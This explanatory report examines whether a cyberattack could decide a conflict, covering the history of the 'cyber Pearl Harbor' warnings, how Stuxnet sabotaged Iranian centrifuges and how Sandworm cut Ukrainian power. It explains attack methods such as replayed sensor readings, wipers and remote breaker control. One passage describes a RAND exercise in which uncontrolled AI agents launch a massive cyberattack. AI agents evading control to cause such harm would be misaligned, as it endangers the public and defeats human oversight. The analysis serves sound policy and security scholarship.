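# Could a cyberattack decide a conflict on its own? The "cyber Pearl Harbor" debate and the limits of cyberweapons

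## What is a "cyber Pearl Harbor", and what would count as decisive?

A "cyber Pearl Harbor" is an imagined surprise attack through computer networks that catastrophically harms a country, usually by shutting down its electricity, water, banks or transport. The name recalls the Japanese air raid of 7 December 1941 on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, which killed 2,402 people and brought the United States into the Second World War. American officials and security writers have warned of such an attack since the early 1990s, at first calling it an "electronic Pearl Harbor". None has happened so far, and many scholars of war and intelligence doubt that one will, or think that the victim would repair the damage and go on fighting.

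A cyber operation uses flaws in computer systems, or in how people use them, to spy on, disrupt or damage an adversary. States do this to each other every day, but these operations are more modest than a "cyber Pearl Harbor". The debate is over whether one could ever decide a conflict on its own, with no army behind it. The answer depends a good deal on what "decide" means, which the people who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor seldom defined.

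### From Schwartau to Panetta

Winn Schwartau, an American computer-security writer, probably coined the phrase. In 1991 he told a congressional committee that government and business computers were practically defenceless. Robert Steele, a former spy who endorsed one of Schwartau's books, credits him with the term. Lawson and Middleton's 2019 study *Cyber Pearl Harbor* also starts the phrase's history in 1991, though Straub's *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021) lists three other people with some claim to coining it.

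RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the Pentagon, turned the worry into a game. *The Day After 2*, by the communication scholar Sean Lawson (2026), traces RAND's "Day After" exercises to a 1983 television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. *"The Day After ..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) applied the idea to the spread of nuclear weapons. From January to June 1995, senior national security figures and executives from telecommunications and computer companies played "The Day After... in Cyberspace" for a Pentagon office, according to Nextgov's *Geography no safeguard against information warfare* (1996). In the scenario for a sequel, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a Middle East crisis.

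RAND did not offer these scenarios as forecasts. In *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996) allowed that commercial developers might build adequate protection as they ran into problems. They also reported that players took the danger far more seriously the more they learned and argued about it. The players may have been learning something true, but their growing alarm is poor evidence that real attacks would work, because the scenarios assumed that they would.

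Officials used the phrase with varying confidence. In June 1996, CIA director John Deutch told the Senate that he did not know whether an electronic Pearl Harbor would come, but he predicted "some very, very large and uncomfortable incidents" (Air Force Magazine, 1996). Seven months later, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, used the phrase when it asked for $3 billion over five years to strengthen military networks (Government Executive, 1997).

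The fullest early version came from Richard Clarke, then the White House coordinator for infrastructure protection and counter-terrorism, in a speech on the 1998 anniversary of the Pearl Harbor raid. USIS Washington File's *Excerpts* (1998) preserve much of it. Clarke thought the comparison with 1941 too mild. Japan struck one place and left American industry alone, he said, whereas an electronic attack would target civilian infrastructure and industry nationwide. He added that no one could count the enemy's strength in advance, as the Navy had counted Japanese battleships. His evidence included a February 1998 case in which intruders took control of more than 20 military logistics computers while forces were preparing to leave for the Persian Gulf. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders turned out to be two 14-year-olds from San Francisco. He also cited an exercise called Eligible Receiver,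 in which a Pentagon team broke into the Pentagon's critical computers using techniques freely available on the internet.

Clarke ended by saying that if the government took the four measures he proposed, the country could recover from the attack and rebuild its strength as his parents' generation had. So even he thought that defeat, if it came, would result from failing to prepare rather than from the attack itself.

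George Smith looked at much the same evidence that year and found it weak. His article *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, challenged a widely used statistic that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports, which its analysts multiplied by 500 because they assumed that victims report only 0.2 per cent of intrusions. Smith also noted that the Pentagon said its Eligible Receiver team had proved it could take down the country's power, but would not show the proof, and that one of the Defense Science Board report's main authors was an executive at a company that sold computer security.

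Clarke returned to the subject in *Cyber War* (2010), written with Robert Knake, a specialist in cyber policy. In their scenario, the most lurid of the well-known ones, a foreign state takes about 15 minutes to black out cities across the United States, set refineries on fire, derail trains and kill thousands of people, without sending any soldiers into the country.

Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, brought the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" to its widest audience in October 2012. The Daily Beast's *U.S. Not Ready for Cyber War Hostile Hackers Could Launch* (2013) quotes his warning that attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals or contaminate water supplies. The result, according to his remarks in The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*, would "paralyze and shock the nation". In a later interview published by C4ISRNET, a military technology outlet, he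 described the speech as a kind of shock therapy for the public. He had also wanted the new Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations, to know that it had his support, and he insisted that the danger was real.

### What an attacker does to a computer

Physics Today's *Cyberattack threat at Pearl Harbor scale* (2012) notes that an attack on Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was one of the incidents behind Panetta's speech. The attack is a useful example for explaining the basic terms.

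An oil company's office computers, or IT, handle email, contracts and payroll, while its operational technology, or OT, runs physical equipment such as pumps and valves. At a power company, OT runs breakers and turbines. Aramco's attackers used a wiper, malicious software that destroys data so that machines stop working. The security scholar Thomas Rid said in the BBC's *Is cyber-warfare really that scary?* that it turned office computers into "unusable bricks". Oil production continued because the damage was limited to office computers.

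To break into a company like this, an attacker usually looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a system. For example, a mail program might mishandle one kind of attachment. The exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of the flaw. If the program's maker does not yet know about the flaw, it is a zero-day, and the company has no fix to install. Once inside, the attacker can work through the network by hand or release a worm, malicious software that spreads between machines without human help, sometimes to machines its author never meant to reach. An attacker can also do some harm without getting in. A botnet, a large set of hijacked machines under one attacker's control, can send a company's website so much traffic that customers cannot reach it.

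Most of the scenes in Panetta's speech would require an attacker to control operational technology (OT), which is much harder than wiping office computers. Rid compared it to entering a building, finding a hidden engine room and changing the settings so that the engine does exactly what the intruder wants without its operators noticing. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, did this. Rid also said that getting into one hospital is not very hard, but getting into hospitals across London is far harder.

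### Surprise, damage and decision

"Cyber Pearl Harbor" can mean a cyberattack that comes as a surprise, one that does great damage, or one that settles the conflict. An attack can do one of these without the others. James Lewis, a cybersecurity expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor that he could easily imagine a surprise cyberattack but could hardly think of one that would kill a lot of people. A surprise attack that does great damage can still fail to win the war, as Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor did in 1941.

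Straub also breaks the phrase down into the attacker's goal, the event and its impact. His scheme is useful for sorting past incidents, but it does not help much here, because by "impact" he means that the public recognizes the danger and demands action. That is close to the opposite of what an attacker hoping to win would want.

In this report, an attack is decisive if by itself it leaves the victim unable to fight on or retaliate, or forces it to concede. This bar is deliberately high, so a blackout that costs billions and kills hundreds does not meet it if the government restores power and goes to war. Straub quotes a version of the cyber Pearl Harbor from another scholar, James Wirtz, in which a weaker country combines a cyberattack with conventional military operations and presents the United States with a fait accompli. This may be the most plausible version, but the cyberattack in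 it is not decisive by itself, because it helps the troops who decide the outcome.

An attacker could try to meet the definition by disarming the victim, so that its forces cannot fight or strike back. John Arquilla, a professor of defence analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School, doubted that a single attack could do this, since cyberspace has no "Battleship Row" where one raid could hit everything. Yet he also thought that disrupting civilian networks could virtually cripple armed forces in the field, because they depend on infrastructure that the government does not own. To meet the definition, the attack would have to cripple all the victim's forces, or at least all that could retaliate, for long enough that the attacker could benefit. John Robb, a former Special Operations pilot who writes about warfare, dismissed the whole idea in 2012, arguing that nuclear weapons still dominate the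 world.

Clarke and Panetta mostly meant the paralysis of a society, in which power, money, fuel and communications fail together and the country cannot keep a war going. An attack would have to be broad and long-lasting to do this. Six hours without electricity would disrupt a country briefly, but six months without it might leave no functioning economy to supply an army. But in Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant, said he expects a big attack to hit a few targets or a single industry, because an attacker would waste its best tools by using them on everything.

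Coercion can succeed with less damage from the malware, but it depends more on politics. The victim could keep fighting, but its government gives in because it fears what comes next. The government must know who is attacking and what they want, and it must believe that more harm will follow if it refuses and that the harm will stop if it agrees. The secrecy that helps an intruder get in makes these conditions harder to meet. Lewis also argued that taking down the American grid might simply galvanise the country to act.

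### The script, and the "day after" an AI attack

Lawson has been the most persistent critic of the warnings. In an earlier essay, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, he described "cyber-doom scenarios", in which attacks on infrastructure lead to economic or even social collapse. He argued from military history and research into how people behave in disasters that such collapse is unrealistic. In *Is 'Pearl Harbor' still a valid cyber metaphor?*, he and Michael Middleton later argued that the warnings had done harm, because officials kept watching for an attack on infrastructure and so were focused on the wrong threat in 2016, when Russia's operations against the American presidential election took a quite different form.

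*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that would follow a catastrophe involving AI. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. According to Curi, much of the companies' planning goes into educating members of Congress, in the hope of shaping the legislation they later write.

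Lawson calls this a replay of a thirty-year-old script in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public panics, and Washington acts only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario moves it sooner. News media then report the worry of serious people as if it were evidence. Warnings in the 1990s were similar. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998 (*S. Hrg. 105-614*), the computer scientist Peter Neumann said that it might take an event on the scale of Chernobyl to raise awareness enough. RAND has revived its old exercise format for AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players advise the President during a massive cyberattack and learn, a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents are behind it.

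Lawson's criticism does not fit the AI companies perfectly. OpenAI told Curi that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable, and Lawson grants that planning for bad events is sensible. His criticism explains why people seeking budgets or laws would issue such warnings whether or not the danger was real. That is a good reason to discount the warnings as evidence, but it does not show whether the attack is possible.

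The absence of a cyber Pearl Harbor so far does not prove that one is impossible. Straub observes that several of the things Smith played down in 1998 have since happened. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, argued in 2012 that adversaries should be judged by what they can do, and that anyone very good at cyber espionage could also cause something that feels like a cyber Pearl Harbor. States may have held back because they feared retaliation. Paul Nakasone, who once led both the NSA and Cyber Command, told Axios that foreign governments know the United States would not necessarily limit its response to cyberspace.

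If the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is p every year, independently of other years, the chance of seeing none in the 35 years from 1991 to 2026 is (1 − p)^35. At p = 5 per cent, that is about one in six. It falls below one in twenty only when p passes roughly 8 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against people who kept saying that an attack was imminent, but much weaker evidence against those who say that one could happen some day. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, yet the period included no direct war between great powers, when a state would have most reason to try such an attack, and for nearly all of it the attackers were people working at human speed.

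The newer forecasts are easier to check because they include time frames. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, told Axios in February 2026 that an attack of unprecedented scale was "assured", perhaps in one year or in five. The forecast by the insiders who spoke to Curi runs until October 2027.

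## What did Stuxnet achieve, and what did it cost to build?

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, from about 2007 to 2010. It was the first cyber operation known to have destroyed industrial equipment in another country, so people who fear a cyber Pearl Harbor and people who doubt it both cite it as evidence. Analysts generally attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and in 2012 American officials described the operation to a New York Times reporter in some detail.

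### The plant and its weakness

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in the lighter kind that sustains a chain reaction. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers join many into a cascade, where each stage passes its richer gas to the next. A cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can make a bomb.

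Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was an obsolete European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen and passed on, and it broke constantly. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German security expert Ralph Langner (2013) explains that Iran coped by building centrifuges faster than they crashed and by adding a protection system that most such plants do not need. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from the cascade so that the rest could keep running. If several centrifuges in one stage were cut off and pressure rose, another valve let gas escape. Iran could not have kept enriching uranium without this system, and the first version of Stuxnet attacked it.

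### Years of preparation

The attackers had to know which controllers ran which valves, how the sensors worked and how the rotors failed. Such knowledge is hard to steal through a network. In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton points out that engineers pass much of it to each other without writing it down, so an attacker needs human spies, who are expensive and can be caught.

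They also needed somewhere to test the code. Langner infers from its complexity that they ran it on a working copy of an IR-1 cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. Peace News' *US/Israel responsible for major cyber attack* summarises a January 2011 New York Times report of two years of testing at Dimona, Israel's nuclear weapons complex, on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's.

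An early version of Stuxnet was apparently at work in Natanz by late 2007, according to *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows nuclear programmes. Somebody uploaded a copy that year to a website that checks files for viruses, but antivirus companies took six years to recognise what it was.

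The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so someone had to carry the worm inside. Langner thinks the early version travelled on an engineer's laptop or on a USB stick with an infected settings file. The 2009 version could copy itself between computers on a trusted network, which suggests to him that the attackers had lost their direct route to the right people's machines and went through less protected targets instead. WeLiveSecurity's *Stuxnet Information and Resources 3* (2011) reports the security company Symantec's finding that the worm's makers used five Iranian organisations as staging posts. In Langner's account, contractors unwittingly carried the worm past the guards and plugged it in.

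### Pressure and speed

The early version attacked by raising the pressure in the centrifuges. When a particular combination of conditions occurred in the plant, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop to the control room. Meanwhile it closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The code also misled the pressure controllers so that the relief valves stayed shut. The rising pressure put stress on the rotors. The code ended each attack before the gas could solidify and destroy hundreds of centrifuges at once.

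The later version changed the speed of the rotors. An IR-1 centrifuge normally turns at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. Stuxnet sent commands to raise that to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later, it sent commands to slow the machines almost to a stop and then return them to full speed, over 50 minutes. A rotor vibrates violently as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass could break it.

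It is hard to tell even from the code how destructive this was. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the aluminium rotor flies apart at about the top speed Stuxnet ordered, 1,410 revolutions per second. But the equipment accelerated too slowly to reach that speed. A centrifuge could gain only about 317 revolutions per second in 15 minutes, so one that started at 1,007, a speed Iran often used, would reach 1,324. It might still break on the way if it passed through one of the dangerous speeds.

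Langner found that Stuxnet showed operators recorded readings only during the pressure attack, although popular accounts usually place them in the speed attack. During the speed attack, the controller's normal program stopped running, so any screen showing rotor speed would have kept its last value. That would have looked normal because the speed hardly ever changes. Langner adds that experienced staff could have heard the change in speed if they had taken off their ear protectors.

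### Spread and discovery

Stuxnet eventually infected roughly 100,000 computers worldwide. Langner says contractors carried the worm to their other clients, whose remote connections then took it abroad. He rejects the usual account, in which a programming error let it escape from Natanz on an engineer's laptop that had caught it from an infected controller. He says this is technically impossible because the controllers held only the code that attacked the centrifuges, not the code that spread the worm. Stuxnet also reported the machines it infected to its makers, so he thinks they expected and accepted that it would spread beyond Natanz, mostly to computers they had not chosen.

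VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus firm, found Stuxnet in June 2010. The 2009 version carried several zero-days and stolen digital certificates, which helped it spread but also made it conspicuous to researchers. Microsoft soon patched the flaws in Windows, making them much less useful for another attack.

By then the attackers could not have stopped the worm. Langner found nothing in the code that would let them disable it on an infected controller, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider cut the worm's link to their servers, leaving it to run without them.

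### How many centrifuges, and how much delay?

The best evidence of damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, which had cameras and inspectors at Natanz. Warrick (2011) reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that the cameras recorded workers hauling away crates of broken equipment. Over about six months from late 2009, Iran dismantled more than a tenth of the plant's centrifuges.

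Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, nearly 12 per cent of the 8,692 installed at the plant's peak. The IAEA's report of February 2010 gives a larger number because it counts disconnected centrifuges, not replaced ones. Iran had disconnected 11 cascades, or 1,804 centrifuges, about a fifth of the total. These were not necessarily broken, and the institute's *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* notes that the IAEA gave no reason for the disconnection.

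Stuxnet may not have broken all of the estimated 1,000 centrifuges that Iran replaced. IR-1 centrifuges failed at around 10 per cent a year anyway, which for a plant of this size would mean some 430 in six months. Albright and colleagues considered whether Iran had installed a bad batch, though they found it odd that such a batch would run for months before failing. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment that the code targeted. Langner is more cautious still, since nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the worm infected. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, did admit in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Taken together, this evidence makes Stuxnet the most likely cause of the unusual losses, but it does not establish how many centrifuges the worm destroyed.

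Enrichment hardly suffered. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were breaking, and stayed up afterwards. Iran had given priority to the cascades that were already enriching, and it had plenty of spares. Albright and colleagues note that output remained far below what the machines should have produced, so it might have risen further without the worm. All enrichment at Natanz also stopped in mid-November 2010, a rare halt that *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, from the United States Institute of Peace, calls unexplained.

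In February 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security said Stuxnet had a significant effect, rattling the Iranians and delaying the plant's expansion, in an analysis quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. But the same analysis, as reported in the Iran Times, concluded that the worm had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. The Institute thought the centrifuge losses might still matter in the long run, because Iran perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had already used up about 11,000.

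Estimates of the overall delay vary more widely, from less than three months (Slayton) to two years (Langner). The American government estimated a year and a half to two years, which others thought too high. Each figure depends on a guess about how fast Iran's programme would have expanded without interference. Slayton's fits the production record better, but the longer estimates are more plausible if the programme's engineers lost a lot of time looking for faults they hadn't caused.

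### The price of a delay

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay, then a researcher at the University of California, argued that Stuxnet supports the opposite of three beliefs held by many writers: that the internet helps weak countries against strong ones, that attack is easier than defence, and that deterrence fails because attackers can stay anonymous. Two strong states attacked a weaker one. They needed spies, nuclear engineers and a test plant as well as programmers, and the result was at most a delay. Deterrence was also working, as they chose a hidden weapon to avoid the risks of open force. Slayton's research fits this last point, since she notes that Israel had proposed bombing Natanz and the United States wanted to prevent it.

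Slayton also estimated the operation's costs. According to her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions, though she claims only order-of-magnitude precision. Skilled labour made up most of the costs on both sides, and the attackers' main expense was intelligence.

Stuxnet may still have been worth its cost. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year. If a three-month delay were worth a quarter of that, it would be worth $2.5 billion to the attackers, well above what she thinks they paid. A government could reasonably pay for such a delay, even repeatedly, without expecting it to settle the conflict.

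In a review for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, the political scientist Brandon Valeriano objected that Natanz was an isolated, hardened target that was cheap to secure. According to Slayton, he also thought Stuxnet was probably an outlier. She replied that an influential case is worth studying even if it is not typical. That is fair, but it does not answer his worry about the cost ratio. An attacker might pay much less to damage an ordinary factory or waterworks, whose designs are less secret, and the owner might pay more to protect it.

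### Did the attackers hold back?

Langner thinks the damage at Natanz is a poor measure of what cyberweapons can do, because Stuxnet's makers deliberately kept it low. The pressure attack stopped short of wrecking whole cascades. The speed attack left the protection system running, although the makers already had code that could have interfered with that system. They wanted the centrifuges to wear out early and the Iranians to blame themselves. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. An attacker who did not mind being noticed could have done more damage for less money.

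This is a good objection to treating 1,000 centrifuges as an upper limit, but it does less to show that Stuxnet could have been decisive. Langner himself calculates that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have set Iran back no more than the two years he attributes to the slower method. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock. Langner compares such a loss with Pakistan's in 1981, when an earthquake destroyed 4,000 centrifuges and the country still got the bomb. Secrecy limited the damage at Natanz, but Iran's spare machines and its ability to make more would also have limited the effect of a more violent attack. Maschmeyer later built a general theory on similar trade-offs in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), arguing that improving any one of an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to weaken the other two.

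Langner also disagrees that only a strong state could carry out such an attack. He grants that terrorists could not build a secret enrichment plant to practise on, but power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a handful of suppliers. Someone who learned to attack one could apply much of that knowledge to others, and many crude attacks at once might do as much harm as one sophisticated attack. Stuxnet cannot settle this point, because its makers tried to damage a single, very unusual plant.

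In *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution*, Kello (2013) draws a different lesson from the period, arguing that cyberweapons widen the range of harm states can do to each other short of war. Stuxnet is a good example, since its makers wrecked machinery in a guarded nuclear plant without starting a war. Kello and Lindsay debated in print, but a reader could accept much of what both say, because a new way to hurt an adversary in peacetime can be important even if it is a poor way to defeat one.

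### What bombs did to the same programme

Production of enriched uranium at Natanz was still rising after Stuxnet. In June 2025, fifteen years after the worm's discovery, Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear programme for 12 days. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except possibly one at Isfahan, whose exact location and condition the IAEA does not know, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Four months later, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told AP (2025) that Iran did not appear to be enriching uranium.

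The damage has also lasted longer. According to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026), Grossi said in late October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. But Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, so they have had to rely mostly on satellite pictures. According to Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), the agency had noticed regular activity there in February that it could not explain, and it could not verify that all enrichment had stopped.

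Even so, the bombing did not end the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA last put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, at 440.9 kilograms, and it has been unable to check what became of it. That may be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). President Trump said that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme, yet he gave it as a major reason for going to war again on 28 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that American intelligence analysts judged in July that continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position.

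Bombing did far more damage than Stuxnet and brought open war, but it did not force Iran to concede either. Stuxnet's failure to force a concession is therefore weak evidence that cyberweapons have any special defect. The physical damage is better evidence, because after years of preparation the worm broke perhaps a tenth of the centrifuges at one plant, and Iran replaced them within months.

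## What happened when hackers cut the power in Ukraine?

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders switched off substations in Ukraine through a computer network, and about 225,000 customers lost power. It was the first blackout publicly acknowledged as the result of a cyberattack. Russian hackers cut power in Kyiv a year later and somewhere in Ukraine again in 2022. In December 2025, hackers attacked energy sites across Poland. Most cyber Pearl Harbor scenarios include a blackout, so these attacks test the idea more directly than Stuxnet did.

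Power stations feed a transmission grid of high-voltage lines, and regional distribution companies lower the voltage and deliver electricity to homes and businesses. The lines meet at substations, where large switches called circuit breakers connect and disconnect them. In a modern grid, dispatchers in a control room use software to monitor the network and open or close breakers remotely. Anyone who takes over that software can open the breakers and black out a town.

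### December 2015: the first blackout

Analysts attribute the 2015 attack to Sandworm, a hacking group that American indictments link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Maschmeyer traces the attack back to 12 May 2014, when Sandworm began emailing employees of the energy companies from a hijacked server at a Portuguese university. The emails offered general information about Ukraine's railways, an unusual subject for electricity workers, but someone opened the attachment.

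The most detailed public account of what followed is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information. The attachments were Word and Excel files that asked readers to enable macros, which are small programs inside a document. Enabling them installed malware called BlackEnergy. The investigators saw no exploit code at any stage, so the attackers apparently relied on tricking readers and on ordinary features of the companies' own systems.

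Sandworm used BlackEnergy to get into the companies' office networks, where it stole passwords. It then reached the control systems through the companies' own remote-access connections, which apparently required only a password. It targeted three distribution companies, each using a different make of control software, so the attackers had to learn all three. They also wrote malicious firmware (the software built into a device) for communications equipment at the substations. SANS and E-ISAC are confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment.

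Maschmeyer counts 19 months of preparation from the first email. SANS and E-ISAC start their timeline in March 2015, which gives nine months. Sandworm spent much of this time learning how to operate an unfamiliar grid. It was lucky to have so long, because according to Maschmeyer, all the companies found signs of the intrusion months before the blackout but none acted.

At about half past three on 23 December, the attackers took over the dispatchers' workstations, locked the staff out and began opening breakers. They struck all three companies within 30 minutes and disconnected about 30 substations. The attackers worked the controls themselves, much as a dispatcher would, rather than leaving malware to open the breakers on its own.

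Much of this account depends on what the companies told investigators. ICS-CERT, the American government's response team for industrial systems, interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not examine the technical evidence independently, according to its alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). The interviews and documents agreed well enough for the team to conclude that outside attackers had caused the outages.

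### Closing the breakers by hand

The attackers had prepared several ways to slow the companies' efforts to restore power. They wiped workstations and servers with a program called KillDisk. They also corrupted the firmware of the devices that pass commands from the control room to substation equipment, so that even a dispatcher with a working computer could not close a breaker remotely. At one or more companies, they had scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off, which would cut power to the company's own computers. They also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. SANS and E-ISAC think this was more likely meant to frustrate customers than to hide the extent of the outage.

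All these measures damaged the remote control system but left the breakers intact, so workers could still close them by hand. To restore power this way, a company sends crews to its substations, where they switch the equipment to local control so that commands from the network have no effect. They check that the line is safe and close the breaker, while dispatchers coordinate by phone or radio so that too much demand does not return at once. The Ukrainian companies used this method to restore power to everyone within six hours.

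Maschmeyer attributes much of the recovery to Soviet-era equipment that staff could still operate manually. But SANS and E-ISAC note that the companies were attractive targets because they had automated a good deal of their distribution network, which let the attackers open breakers remotely at many substations.

Repairing the control systems took much longer than restoring the power. When ICS-CERT published its alert on 25 February 2016, two months after the attack, all three companies were still running under "constrained operations". The corrupted communications devices at the substations were beyond repair, so the companies had to replace them before they could regain remote control. Manual operation takes a lot of labour, because someone has to go to a substation to do what a dispatcher would normally do from a desk, but in an emergency it has the advantage that hackers cannot open the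 breakers over the network.

The blackout was small for a country of Ukraine's size. Maschmeyer estimates that it affected less than 1 per cent of the population and about 0.015 per cent of a day's electricity consumption. The first figure is probably a little low, because he counts 230,000 people, while the American investigators counted 225,000 customers, and one customer is often a whole household. SANS and E-ISAC still rated the effect on the national power system as low. Western media called it an act of cyberwar, but Maschmeyer found that only a few local outlets in Ukraine covered it, and none put it on the front page.

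### December 2016: an attempt to cause lasting damage

Sandworm next targeted Ukrenergo, the company that runs Ukraine's transmission grid. At 11:53 p.m. on 17 December 2016, a Ukrenergo substation near Kyiv shut down, cutting 202.9 megawatts of supply. According to *CRASHOVERRIDE* (Slowik, 2018), a presentation by an analyst who investigated the malware, the company switched to manual control and began restoring power within 30 minutes. It finished in an hour and 15 minutes.

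Maschmeyer concludes that this attack achieved less than the first one. It was shorter and happened when most people were asleep, but it may have interrupted more electricity. Losing 202.9 megawatts for 30 to 75 minutes comes to roughly 100 to 250 megawatt-hours. The first attack interrupted 0.015 per cent of a day's consumption, which is only about 60 megawatt-hours if about 43 million Ukrainians each used 3.2 megawatt-hours a year, the average he cites.

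He also counts 31 months of preparation for the 2016 attack, but he starts from the same May 2014 emails, so this total includes all the work for the first blackout. The two attacks were only 12 months apart, and Sandworm used that time to automate its methods. In 2015 its operators opened the breakers themselves, while in 2016 they used malware, known as Crashoverride or Industroyer, that could send commands directly to grid equipment.

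The blackout may not have been the main purpose of the 2016 attack. Later analysis by Slowik at the industrial security firm Dragos, which Maschmeyer draws on, found that the malware was also meant to disable protective relays made by Siemens. A protective relay monitors a line and trips a breaker if it detects a dangerous current, much as a fuse protects the wiring in a house. With the relays disabled, the most dangerous moment would come after the blackout, when engineers hurried to reconnect lines by hand, as they had done to restore power in 2015. A surge or fault could then burn out equipment before anything cut the current.

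The attack on the relays failed because of a programming mistake. The equipment's communication protocol reversed the order of the numbers in network addresses, and Sandworm had not allowed for this, so its messages to the relays made no sense. Volodymyr Styran, a Ukrainian security expert, told Maschmeyer that the hackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up".

The 75-minute outage is therefore a poor guide to the most damage such an attack could do. A programmer could correct the mistake in the code, and a ruined transformer can take many months to replace. Dragos had estimated that an attack on several sites with this malware might cause a few days of outages, but it thought the more damaging technique would be very difficult to use at scale. Even if the code had worked, Sandworm would have damaged only one substation. To keep a large part of Ukraine without power, it would have needed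 to do the same at many others with different equipment.

### Faster and simpler attacks in 2022

In April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukrainian defenders foiled an attack that used Industroyer2, a new version of the 2016 malware. Industroyer2 was pared down and lacked its predecessor's built-in wiper, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, an investigation by the security firm Mandiant (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023).

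A cyberattack cut power in Ukraine in October 2022. The hacking group Sandworm was inside the victim's network by June, though the security firm Mandiant could not establish how it got in. Sandworm reached a server that hosted the substations' control system and may have had access to it for up to three months. The control software was an outdated version with a feature that let outsiders run commands. The manufacturer had switched this feature off by default in newer versions since 2014. Sandworm used it, together with a tool that came with the software, almost certainly to open the breakers. Security specialists call this living off the land, because the attacker uses what is already in the victim's system. The attacker doesn't have to write special malware, and defenders find the attack harder to notice.

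The power went out on 10 October. Two days later Sandworm released a wiper in the organisation's office network, but it did not touch the control system, where the hackers had already been deleting their traces. Mandiant thought this odd and suggested that different people within Sandworm might not have coordinated their work. Mandiant did not disclose the victim's name, how many customers lost power or for how long, so outsiders cannot properly compare this outage with the earlier ones.

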